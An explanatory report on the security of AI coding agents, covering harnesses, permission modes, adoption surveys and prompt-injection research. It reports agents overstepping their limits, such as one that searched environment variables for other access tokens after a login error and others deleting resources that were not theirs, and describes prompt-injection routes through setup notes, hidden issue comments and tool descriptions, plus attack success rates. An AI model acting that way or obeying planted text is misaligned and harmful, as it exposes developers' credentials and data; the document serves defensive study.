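# Security risks of AI coding agents, and whether security tools keep up with their adoption

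## How a coding agent works and whose access it uses

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop to finish a software task. It reads files, runs commands, edits code, takes in the results, and repeats this until it has nothing left to do. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Many run in a terminal or code editor on the developer's own computer, and some run on remote servers. The developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent does much of what a programmer would do next. This can include installing other people's software and sending changes to the team's shared copy of the code.

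A coding agent needs access to a real machine, and it usually gets that access from the developer who started it. A mistaken command, or one that an attacker caused, runs with the same access as a useful one.

### From suggestions to actions

The AI coding tools of the early 2020s did much less. When GitHub Copilot first appeared in 2021, it sent the code around the cursor to a model and displayed a likely continuation in grey. The developer pressed a key to accept it, then ran and tested the code as usual, so a bad suggestion did nothing until a person had accepted and run it. By 2026, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, agents execute shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer without its graphical interface), install packages, use the network and push code on their own, and many developers leave automatic approval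 switched on.

The model produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "read file" or "run command", and supplies its inputs. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and enforces any permissions that apply. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, written for programmers who build on Claude Code, describes the cycle, which runs roughly as follows.

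1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. The harness checks each tool call against the permission settings and runs it or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation (the contents of a file, say, or an error message) and sends everything back to the model.
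5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

Anthropic describes an example in which a user asks for the failing tests in a named file to be fixed, which takes four turns. In the first turn, the model requests a run of the project's tests, and the harness returns a report of three failures. In the second, the model requests the file under test and the file that contains the tests. In the third, it proposes an edit and then a second test run, which passes. In the fourth, it only tells the user about the fix, in one sentence. The user had named only the file under test, and the model chose the test command and the second file itself. On a larger job, it may make dozens of such calls in sequence and adjust its approach after each result.

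The context window is a single running text that contains the user's words, the vendor's instructions, every file the agent has read and all command output. A comment in a downloaded file reaches the model in the same text as the user's request, so the agent can treat it as an instruction. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. When a command is refused, a rejection message is added to the window in place of the command's output. The model then typically reports that it could not proceed or tries a different approach, and the harness has to check each new attempt.

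The loop can work without any safety controls. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, which passes the model's commands to the shell. Its only safety controls are limits on steps, cost and time, plus an optional confirmation mode. Its developers report scores on a standard set of real bug reports in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Each vendor therefore chooses whether to add permission checks and isolation to a working agent, and the eleven systems differ widely in what they include.

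### What the agent can reach

On an ordinary laptop, the agent that is fixing the tests can typically reach a good deal more than the tests:

- The source code of the project, and most other files in the developer's home folder.
- Environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them so that a test can log in to a database.
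- Cloud keys, which the command-line tools of cloud providers store in the home folder. Depending on the developer's role, they may permit the holder to create or delete servers and data.
- The package registry, a public collection of reusable code. Anyone can download from it, and a developer who maintains a package may also have a stored token that permits new releases.
- The shared repository, where the team keeps the common version of the code and to which the developer's saved credentials allow changes.

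Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the scope of what the agent can do: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Only the first item on the list is obviously related to the request.

A coding agent's commands run with the developer's access because operating systems assign rights by user account. When a developer starts the harness, the system creates a process under the developer's account. Each command the harness launches is a child process that inherits the account, along with the environment variables unless the harness strips them out. When a command tries to open a file, the system compares the account with the file's permissions, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the command. Remote services work in much the same way, since a cloud provider or code host checks whether the key is valid but does not check whether a person or an agent is using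 it. By default, Claude Code adds a line to its commits (saved sets of changes) that credits the agent as co-author, but the user can switch this off, and the line gives the agent no identity or rights of its own.

Coding agents can reach files that are commonly assumed to be off limits. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), an independent manual that its author checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, points out that the folder in which the developer opens the agent is not a sandbox. The file tools ask before they leave the folder, but a shell command, once the user has approved it, can write anywhere the user's account can. The agent can also read the password files that developers exclude from version control. OWASP notes that the exclusion list affects only the version-control program, while the agent reads straight from the disk.

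Developers' machines were a weak point before coding agents arrived. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, written for the consultancy Thoughtworks by security specialists Gumbley and Ryan, observes that developers by necessity hold elevated privileges and bring many outside components directly into production systems. A coding agent adds a process that uses those privileges at machine speed and takes direction from whatever text it reads. OWASP accordingly rates the potential damage from a compromised agent that runs with automatic approval and full access as equal to that from a compromised workstation.

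### The permission settings

Between a proposed command and its execution, harnesses offer a handful of settings. Product names vary, but most settings are versions of these:

- Ask each time: the harness shows a permission prompt, and the action runs only if a person approves it.
- Allow-rules: a saved setting lets every command that matches a pattern, such as the project's test command, run without a prompt.
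- Action classifier: another model allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person.
- Bypass mode: the agent acts with no permission prompts, apart from a few exceptions in some products.
- Sandbox: an isolated environment limits which files, networks and credentials a command can reach, whoever or whatever approved it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls for Codex, which a user can combine freely. The sandbox mode sets what a command can technically do, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a laptop can write only in the current workspace, has no network access, and asks when a task needs more. A "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

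Claude Code's harness used to ask by default before most edits and commands. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions with the action classifier deciding which actions to allow, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. OpenAI offers a comparable reviewer for Codex. It says it keeps the reviewer separate from the working agent because the working agent's job of completing the task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

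The settings also interact. A deny-rule, the opposite of an allow-rule, blocks a matching command in every Claude Code mode, including bypass. Allow-rules have no effect in bypass mode because the harness no longer asks for approval of anything they could exempt. The classifier's default policy lets the agent install packages that the project already lists and push changes to the repository it is working in without a prompt, although Anthropic applies other checks to the content of a push, for example for secrets. The agent on the example laptop can therefore still push to the shared repository, and a team that wants a person to confirm each push has to add a rule requiring it.

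Many teams also write standing instructions for the agent in a text file in the project. Soldani places these at the top of a stack of four layers and argues that confusion between the layers is the most common cause of loss of control. Instructions only advise the model, while the other three layers constrain it. The harness enforces permission rules, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and the outer environment enforces the isolation around the whole session. For example, writing "Never push to the main branch" in a project file makes a push less likely, but a deny-rule in the harness or branch protection on the repository's server can block it.

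### Add-ons, tool servers and build pipelines

Users can extend their agents beyond the five items on the laptop. A tool server is a program that gives the agent more tools, such as ones for querying a database or reading a customer's bug report. Most tool servers connect through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven harnesses and found that eight support this protocol and nine accept skills, which are packaged written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs them. A plugin bundles several such parts. Soldani notes that a Claude Code plugin may contain executable programs, background processes, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments.

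With extensions, not everything a coding agent runs passes through a single checkpoint between the model and the machine. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox constrains only shell commands, and Soldani adds that hooks and local tool servers run outside it. Installing a plugin therefore means installing software that can run with the developer's access. This exposes the developer to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or add-ons they trust and install.

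Some teams also run an agent in their build pipeline, where no developer is present, to review each proposed change. A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, packages and releases a team's code, and it often holds the credentials for publishing. On a public project almost anyone can submit a change, so an agent holding the organisation's credentials reads text written by strangers. OWASP calls this a confused deputy, the traditional name for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Permission prompts help little here because nobody is there to answer them. In unattended runs, current versions of Claude Code by default refuse any action that would need approval, so the team has to decide in advance what to allow.

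### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's account of its action classifier, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager action is a step the agent takes to help with the user's task but which goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. This behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like good problem-solving.

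An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong, typically about how far an action's effects will spread. For example, it may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Another entry in the log looks like an honest mistake. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the computing cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. Honest mistakes are hard to separate from overeagerness. Anthropic describes one deletion of remote branches both as the result of a misinterpreted instruction and as overeager.

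Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, to make the agent serve the attacker's purpose instead of doing the user's task.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When it introduced the classifier, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice. That was the company's judgement of its own models at that time, and it tests each new release for misalignment.

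A compromised tool should be added to Anthropic's four causes as a fifth. Gumbley and Ryan warn that an attacker who controls a tool server, an instruction file or a dependency can use it to feed the agent manipulated instructions or commands, which overlaps with prompt injection. But a compromised tool can also do harm when the model makes no bad decision. The agent proposes a routine installation, the user or the classifier approves it, and the package runs the attacker's code under the developer's account. Anthropic's four causes all concern faults in the agent, and its remedy for each is to block the action. In this case the action looks right, and the harm comes from the code that the installation runs.

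The old principle of least privilege, that a program gets only the access its task needs, limits the damage from all five. Both OWASP and Gumbley and Ryan recommend it for coding agents. It works without anyone diagnosing why an action was dangerous, because a process without a cloud key cannot misuse that key for any reason. Some products apply parts of it. In the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Gemini CLI strips environment variables that look like credentials before it runs a command.

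The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to most programs, though, because it requires knowing beforehand what the task needs. To fix the failing tests, the agent seems to need only the project's files and the test command. But if the cause turns out to be an outdated package, it also needs network access, and if a test reads from a database, it needs a password. The developer's own account already has all of this access, so using it is convenient but dangerous.

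## How widely coding agents are used and what they are allowed to do

OpenAI's June announcement *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users of the coding agent Codex, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were knowledge workers, who mostly used it to make reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Most of the other roughly 4 million were presumably developers.

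OpenAI's later figures are far larger, but they include an unknown share of people who have never used an agent to work on software. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI began to report Codex users together with users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. The joint figure rose from 6 million to 9 million within days, while OpenAI was relaxing its usage limits. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, pointed out that OpenAI had neither defined an active user nor separated newcomers from existing ChatGPT customers who had started an agent task for the first time. The joint count was over 35 million weekly users at the end of September, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), and over 40 million by mid-October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

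### What the developer surveys count

Surveys of developers measure use more directly, though each one reaches a different group. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, got 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), but only about 14,400 people answered the general questions on AI. Among respondents who use AI, 66% use coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily.

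Our World in Data, which republishes the series, cautions that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own site, blog and email list. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear. The survey may well miss some of the heaviest users, because people who now take their simple questions to an agent visit the site less.

Figures over a longer period cover AI tools of any kind, not just agents. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. These figures don't distinguish developers who accept autocomplete suggestions from those who hand over whole tasks. The series ends in 2025 because Stack Overflow then changed the question from tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work.

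JetBrains, which sells code editors and its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers in a sample it describes as globally representative (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). It reports that 90% used coding agents at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most widely used, at 39% worldwide and 47% in the United States, and was the main AI coding tool for 31%. Codex had risen to 16% from 3% in January, when JetBrains (2026) asked over 10,000 developers similar questions. The survey excludes students, hobbyists and the office workers who, according to OpenAI, are the fastest-growing group of Codex users.

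Stack Overflow reports that 66% use Claude Code, while JetBrains reports 39%. The two figures probably have different denominators. If Stack Overflow's 66% is a share of people who use coding agents, and 66% of AI users use coding agents, then about 44% of AI users use Claude Code, which is close to the JetBrains figure.

Another way to measure use is to count the code changes that agents make. A pull request is a proposed change that a team reviews before merging it into the shared version. In July 2026 Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team told the software developer Simon Willison that an agent working in the company's chat channels now lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). The figure describes one team at a company that sells the agent, and it counts a one-line fix the same as a new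 feature. Counts of agent-written commits on GitHub miss private projects. They also rely on traces such as Claude Code's co-author line, so they miss everyone who has switched the line off. They are therefore a lower limit on the number of commits in which an agent took part, and they don't show how much of each commit the agent wrote.

### Leaving the agent alone

Many people who use coding agents still limit what the agents can do on their own. In late April 2026, 59% of the 1,100 developers and other professionals Stack Overflow surveyed used agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). The near-doubling in use calls for some caution, because the share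 who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. Either developers are dividing into those who use agents and those who avoid AI, or the small April sample differs from the large annual one.

The annual survey, published in October, suggests similar restraint in which tasks people give AI. Respondents mostly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Nearly half (48%) said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and under 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

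These answers describe how closely developers watch their agents and how they intend to use them, which is a poor guide to what the agents are allowed to do. A developer can watch an agent closely and sincerely report never leaving it on autopilot, yet have a settings file that lets most of its commands run without asking for approval.

### What the settings show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures on the settings themselves. It argues for replacing permission prompts with the company's action classifier, so Anthropic had a reason to select figures that make prompts look weak. Unlike survey answers, though, the figures come from usage records and don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. The figures on allow-rules date from June 2026, two months before the classifier became the default on most individual and team plans.

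| Setting in Claude Code | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shell allow-rule made by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users | Any such rule, however narrow |
| Rule allowing any shell command | 5% | Base unclear |
| Rule for an interpreter, such as Python or Node | Another 43% | Base unclear |
| Bypass mode, or "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users | Anyone who has ever done either |
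| Bypass mode from the start | 25% of interactive sessions | Sessions, so frequent users weigh more |

The percentages in the second and third rows can be read in two ways. If 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who made a shell rule made a very broad one. If they are shares of the users with a rule, the two groups together make up about 24% of active users. So roughly a quarter to a half of active command-line users had saved a rule that lets the agent run almost anything. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

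The 62% figure overstates how many people switched off all prompts, because it also includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command, and they may be much the larger group. The 25% figure is more informative, because in those sessions the agent started work with no prompts to answer. However, Anthropic doesn't break it down by environment, so it counts bypass-mode sessions in a disposable container with no credentials together with riskier ones on a laptop full of cloud keys.

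### Why a rule for Python covers almost everything

When the model proposes a shell command, the harness compares the command's text with the user's saved allow rules. If the command matches any of them, it runs without asking the user, unless a deny rule or another check stops it. Before those checks, the saved rules together allow at least as many commands as the broadest rule allows alone.

Suppose the developer with the failing tests has saved twenty rules. Nineteen are narrow, such as one that lets the agent list the files in a folder. The twentieth allows any command that begins with "python". It also looks narrow because it names a single program, and a developer on a Python project will have seen dozens of prompts for it.

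Python, however, is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives as text. Those instructions can read, change and delete files, contact servers and start other programs, including the shell. Almost any command that would have brought up a prompt therefore has a Python equivalent that runs without one, so the nineteen careful rules add almost nothing to what the agent can do. The agent is still limited by controls that act on a command's effects instead of its wording, chiefly the rights of the user's account and the sandbox, if there is one.

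This matters even when the agent has no bad intention. Models often write short scripts, for instance to reformat a data file, and the language a model picks can determine whether the user sees a prompt before a deletion. Less obvious rules have a milder version of this problem. A rule that allows the project's test command also allows whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited those files.

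Anthropic treats interpreter rules, such as one allowing Python, as equivalent in practice to allowing everything. When a user turns on the action classifier, the harness suspends these rules, because matching commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, even if the user saved them months earlier.

### Why people grant the access

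Such figures have at least three possible explanations, and each predicts different behaviour. The common one is that developers grant access before they understand the risks. If that were so, they would grant it just as readily when the stakes were high, and better-informed developers would grant less. If the cause were convenience, developers would know the risks but become less careful as prompts piled up and deadlines approached, and they would choose a safer option if it took no extra effort. If they were weighing the risks against the benefits, they would grant broad access on an isolated test machine and narrow access near production.

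In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners how they make these decisions. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use agents, then turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 people completed. They recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so the sample is not random. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and 13 of the 18 worked at companies with more than 500 employees. All the data are self-reported. The researchers asked only 107 people about permissions, excluding the eight who had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of those eight may have always used bypass mode, in which case the study missed the people whose reasons would have been most interesting.

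Much of what the 107 reported fits a considered trade-off:

- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.
- 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.
- 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
- 67.3% were less willing when a request did not fit the task.
- 56.1% would never grant root access, which is full administrative control of the machine.

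Three interviewees said they relaxed because the agent ran in a sandbox, and another relied on backups and version control to undo mistakes. Their behavior is hard to explain by ignorance of the risks alone. In Stack Overflow's April survey of 1,100 people, software architects were more worried about security than full-stack developers (67% against 46%) but also more likely to use agents daily (52% against 40%). If ignorance explained the use of agents, we would expect the more worried group to use them less, though the groups in this survey are small.

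Developers tend not to follow their stated principles under pressure. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, read none of the generated code. Another said that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents may also overstate how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but in the same survey only 48% said they read the requests carefully, and in Anthropic's records, users approved 97% of prompts.

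Willison put convenience ahead of what he knew about prompt injection. He told the Claude Code team that he was deeply aware of the risks, still mostly ran Claude Code in bypass mode, and felt "incredibly guilty about it". Wu said that in early 2025 she read every permission prompt extremely carefully and often refused, but gradually delegated more as the models improved. Users may approve more requests because the models have improved or because they have become less vigilant, and the approvals alone don't show which. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

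Users' lack of knowledge is still part of the explanation, though they misunderstand the settings more than the danger. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaves, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none. While 62% of respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, any command on an ordinary laptop can read the passwords and cloud keys stored there, so a person who means to refuse access can still grant it by saving a rule that allows Python commands. It is unknown how many people both refuse such access and save such a rule, because Anthropic's users and the survey's respondents are different groups.

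Anthropic's two figures on broad rules also suggest that many users don't realize how much access they are granting. Only 5% of users had a rule that explicitly allowed every command, but more than eight times as many had a rule that named a familiar program, such as Python, and in effect allowed nearly every command. Convenience probably explains some of the difference, since Python developers see prompts for Python most often. But it would be odd for so many people to consider and reject total access, then knowingly grant nearly the same thing.

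The claim that access comes before understanding is therefore true only in a narrower sense. Most practitioners in these studies know that an agent can do damage, and when they have time, they take more care if the stakes are higher. They are worse at judging how much a saved setting allows an agent to do, and that setting stays in force even after they become less careful.

Many users would accept tighter limits if the tools made them easy to set. In the survey, 56% wanted finer control over what an agent can reach, and 58% wanted a lasting record of what it had done. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. Willison had begun using the action classifier by default about three weeks before the interview, as one would expect when a safer option takes no effort to use. He said he did not yet understand it well enough to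 know how safe it was.

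## Hostile instructions in the text an agent reads

A coding agent reads far more text than its user writes, and strangers wrote much of it. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. A saved rule that allows any Python command does limited harm while the agent acts only on its user's wishes, but if the agent follows the planted instructions, the same rule lets the attacker run any Python command through it.

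### From planted text to a command

Suppose the developer with the failing tests has downloaded the project from a public repository, and somebody has added a paragraph to its setup notes that tells AI assistants to complete an extra step before they run the tests. The developer asks the agent to fix the tests. The agent opens the notes to find out how the project runs them, and the harness adds the whole file to the context window. The model now has a request from the user and what looks like a requirement of the project, and it proposes commands that satisfy both. If an allow-rule covers the extra command, or the session is in bypass mode, the harness runs it without asking for approval.

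Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that planted text can work even when it is neutrally worded as a debugging step. The attacker also doesn't have to know the victim's machine. In one of their tests, the planted text told an agent to look for cloud keys. The agent began with a slow scan of the entire disk, then narrowed its search to the home folder. Ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may fail on an unfamiliar computer, but here the model worked out the missing steps.

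Any text that reaches the context window can carry an injection. Liu and colleagues list source files, shared rule files, web pages, chat messages and data from connected services. In the Windsurf editor, a filename was enough, because the editor added filenames to the prompt. Tool servers add another route, since the model reads each tool's description before choosing one. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) planted instructions in such descriptions and found large differences among seven products. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible.

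The developer may be unable to see the hostile text. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on most public projects, and an issue can contain comments that the web page doesn't display. An agent that fetches the raw text still receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe an issue filed in July 2026 on the project behind Google's Gemini CLI. Maintainers saw an ordinary report of a crash, but the issue also contained hidden instructions for the project's issue-sorting agent to expose the access token it was using.

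The risk also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of poisoned repositories, compared several kinds of request across four combinations of agent and model. In all four, requests to run the tests produced the most successful attacks and the fewest warnings to the user. A likely reason is that a project's files normally specify how its tests run, so an extra step there looks like a normal part of running them.

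### Why a model has no firm boundary

Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. If the visitor types a fragment of the database's command language, the database may execute it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database determines what the command does before it fills the gap, so it can only treat the visitor's text as a surname.

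A language model has no equivalent of the gap. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not separate data from instructions internally and only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Everything in the context window reaches it as one sequence of tokens. The harness can put markers around a file to show that the text came from outside, and the vendor can train the model to give such text less weight. Both make an attack less likely to work. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training changes the odds of each continuation without ruling any out. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

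Another problem is that a coding agent should follow some of the instructions it finds. Setup notes, for example, list the packages to install, and an agent that ignored them often couldn't run the tests. The model has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can write a hostile instruction that appears to do so.

Filters that search for suspicious wording can miss attacks and flag innocent text. David C advises caution about blocking known bad phrases because attackers can rephrase an instruction endlessly. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched a month of GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injections. After they removed text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from programmers discussing or testing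 for prompt injection.

A language model used as a filter was hardly more precise. It labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32. The model also labelled 11 real attacks as something milder. Nakibly and Babo had tuned the search to catch as much as possible and gave the model only the title, the hidden text and a little background, so a filter inside a product could do better. But a filter with so many false alarms would constantly interrupt ordinary work, and one that flagged fewer items would miss more attacks.

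Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, harshly criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker whose text is caught can usually reword it and try again. David C recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, and passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could.

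### The three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- Access to private data, such as source code or passwords.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can influence.
- A way to send data out.

The agent on the example laptop usually meets all three conditions, since it can read the cloud keys in the home folder, reads the downloaded project, and can make web requests. A web request can carry a stolen password in its address, so even a tool that only loads images can send data out, as can a tool that posts public comments. Willison describes a tool server for GitHub that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read issues from strangers, read private repositories and publish proposed changes.

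Removing any one of the conditions stops the theft, even if the model follows every instruction from the attacker. Willison notes that vendors who fixed reported attacks usually did so by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. That works when the vendor controls the product's tools, but it doesn't help a developer who connects one tool that reads private files to another that posts to the web.

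The three conditions concern theft, but an attacker may have other goals. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in GitHub issues and proposed changes, 19 were attempts to steal secrets. Another 16 tried to use the agent for other tasks, such as promoting the attacker's projects or adding a backdoor, and 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or a change. An agent with no network access can still delete files or write harmful code that the developer later runs.

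### Measurements from 2025 to late 2026

The early tests found that agents obeyed planted instructions most of the time. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 314 attacks into rule files, the standing instructions that developers often copy from the internet, and asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to tidy up a codebase. The attacks' success rate ranged from 41% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84% for Cursor in one of five projects. Both editors ran with automatic approval on, so the figures measure how readily the models of May 2025 complied, but not how many commands a person would have refused.

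The researchers counted an attack as successful if the commands the agent ran at least partly matched the one the attacker wanted. In a manual check of 339 results, about 90% of the successes had carried out the whole intended action, which suggests that the loose criterion inflated the figures only a little. The attacker's wording mattered a great deal. In a smaller trial with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded however the researchers phrased the user's request, but one plainer version of the planted text never worked and another worked only once.

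A frequently repeated figure, that prompt injection attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences, comes from *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026), a review of 78 studies. The review includes no new experiments, and its success rates come mainly from three of those studies. In its table of six detection systems, adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text to beat the particular defence, succeed 78% to 93% of the time. The 85% figure is therefore roughly the average, and the rate is lower for two of the six systems.

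The review has other problems too. It counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in its abstract, but 31 and 12 in its introduction. It also gives the success rate for data theft in *Your AI, My Shell* as 84%, when the actual figure was 56%, the lowest of any category. Its table is still useful for comparing how those six systems performed before and after they faced adaptive attacks. Before then, their developers had reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through, and in some cases fewer than 3%.

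Results for newer models are very different. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attempt counted as a success if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

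| Model and product | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Action classifier | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that the classifier would become the default, but they show very little about the classifier. If the bypass-mode average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The classifier could hardly improve on that, and the difference between 2 and 0 may be chance. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. In Codex, where the model followed hostile instructions more often, automatic review cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

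Even with 0 successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range) if the attempts were independent. But the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent. Counting each scenario once gives 0 in 72, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

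The more serious limitation is that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them when they failed against the new ones. The test therefore shows real progress against attacks that worked on the old model, but not how well the new models would resist someone who spent a week attacking them specifically.

The tuning also complicates the comparison with Codex. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about cross-model comparisons in a similar test by the security company Gray Swan, whose attacking system had trained against Claude models. Such attacks might work best on other Claude models, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to fix the old one's weaknesses. For the Codex comparison, Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection without either company's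 browser safeguards, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a newer version of its automatic review.

Anthropic's Cat Wu nevertheless told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", which Willison (2026) quoted when the classifier became the default. Even a very low success rate leaves a substantial risk if attacks are numerous. If each attack has a 0.09% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 9% over 100 independent attacks and about 59% over 1,000. At 5.83%, the rate for Codex with automatic review, the chance of at least one success passes one half at the twelfth attack.

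Real encounters aren't independent. Text that fails against a model once will probably fail again, so an attacker who posts the same text in 1,000 places is less likely to succeed than calculated, though one who learns from each failure is more likely to.

Most agents will encounter far fewer than 1,000 attacks. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, and found about one hidden attack per 3.3 million. At that rate, an agent reading them at random would have to read more than 3 billion to encounter 1,000 attacks. Their count excludes visible attacks and those in code, so the true rate is higher, and attackers don't choose their targets at random.

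### Newer independent tests

Several studies from the second half of 2026 report far higher attack success rates than Trajectory Labs did, though mostly for older models. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), standard injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code was safer partly because it completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack (36.7%, compared with 70% for Codex).

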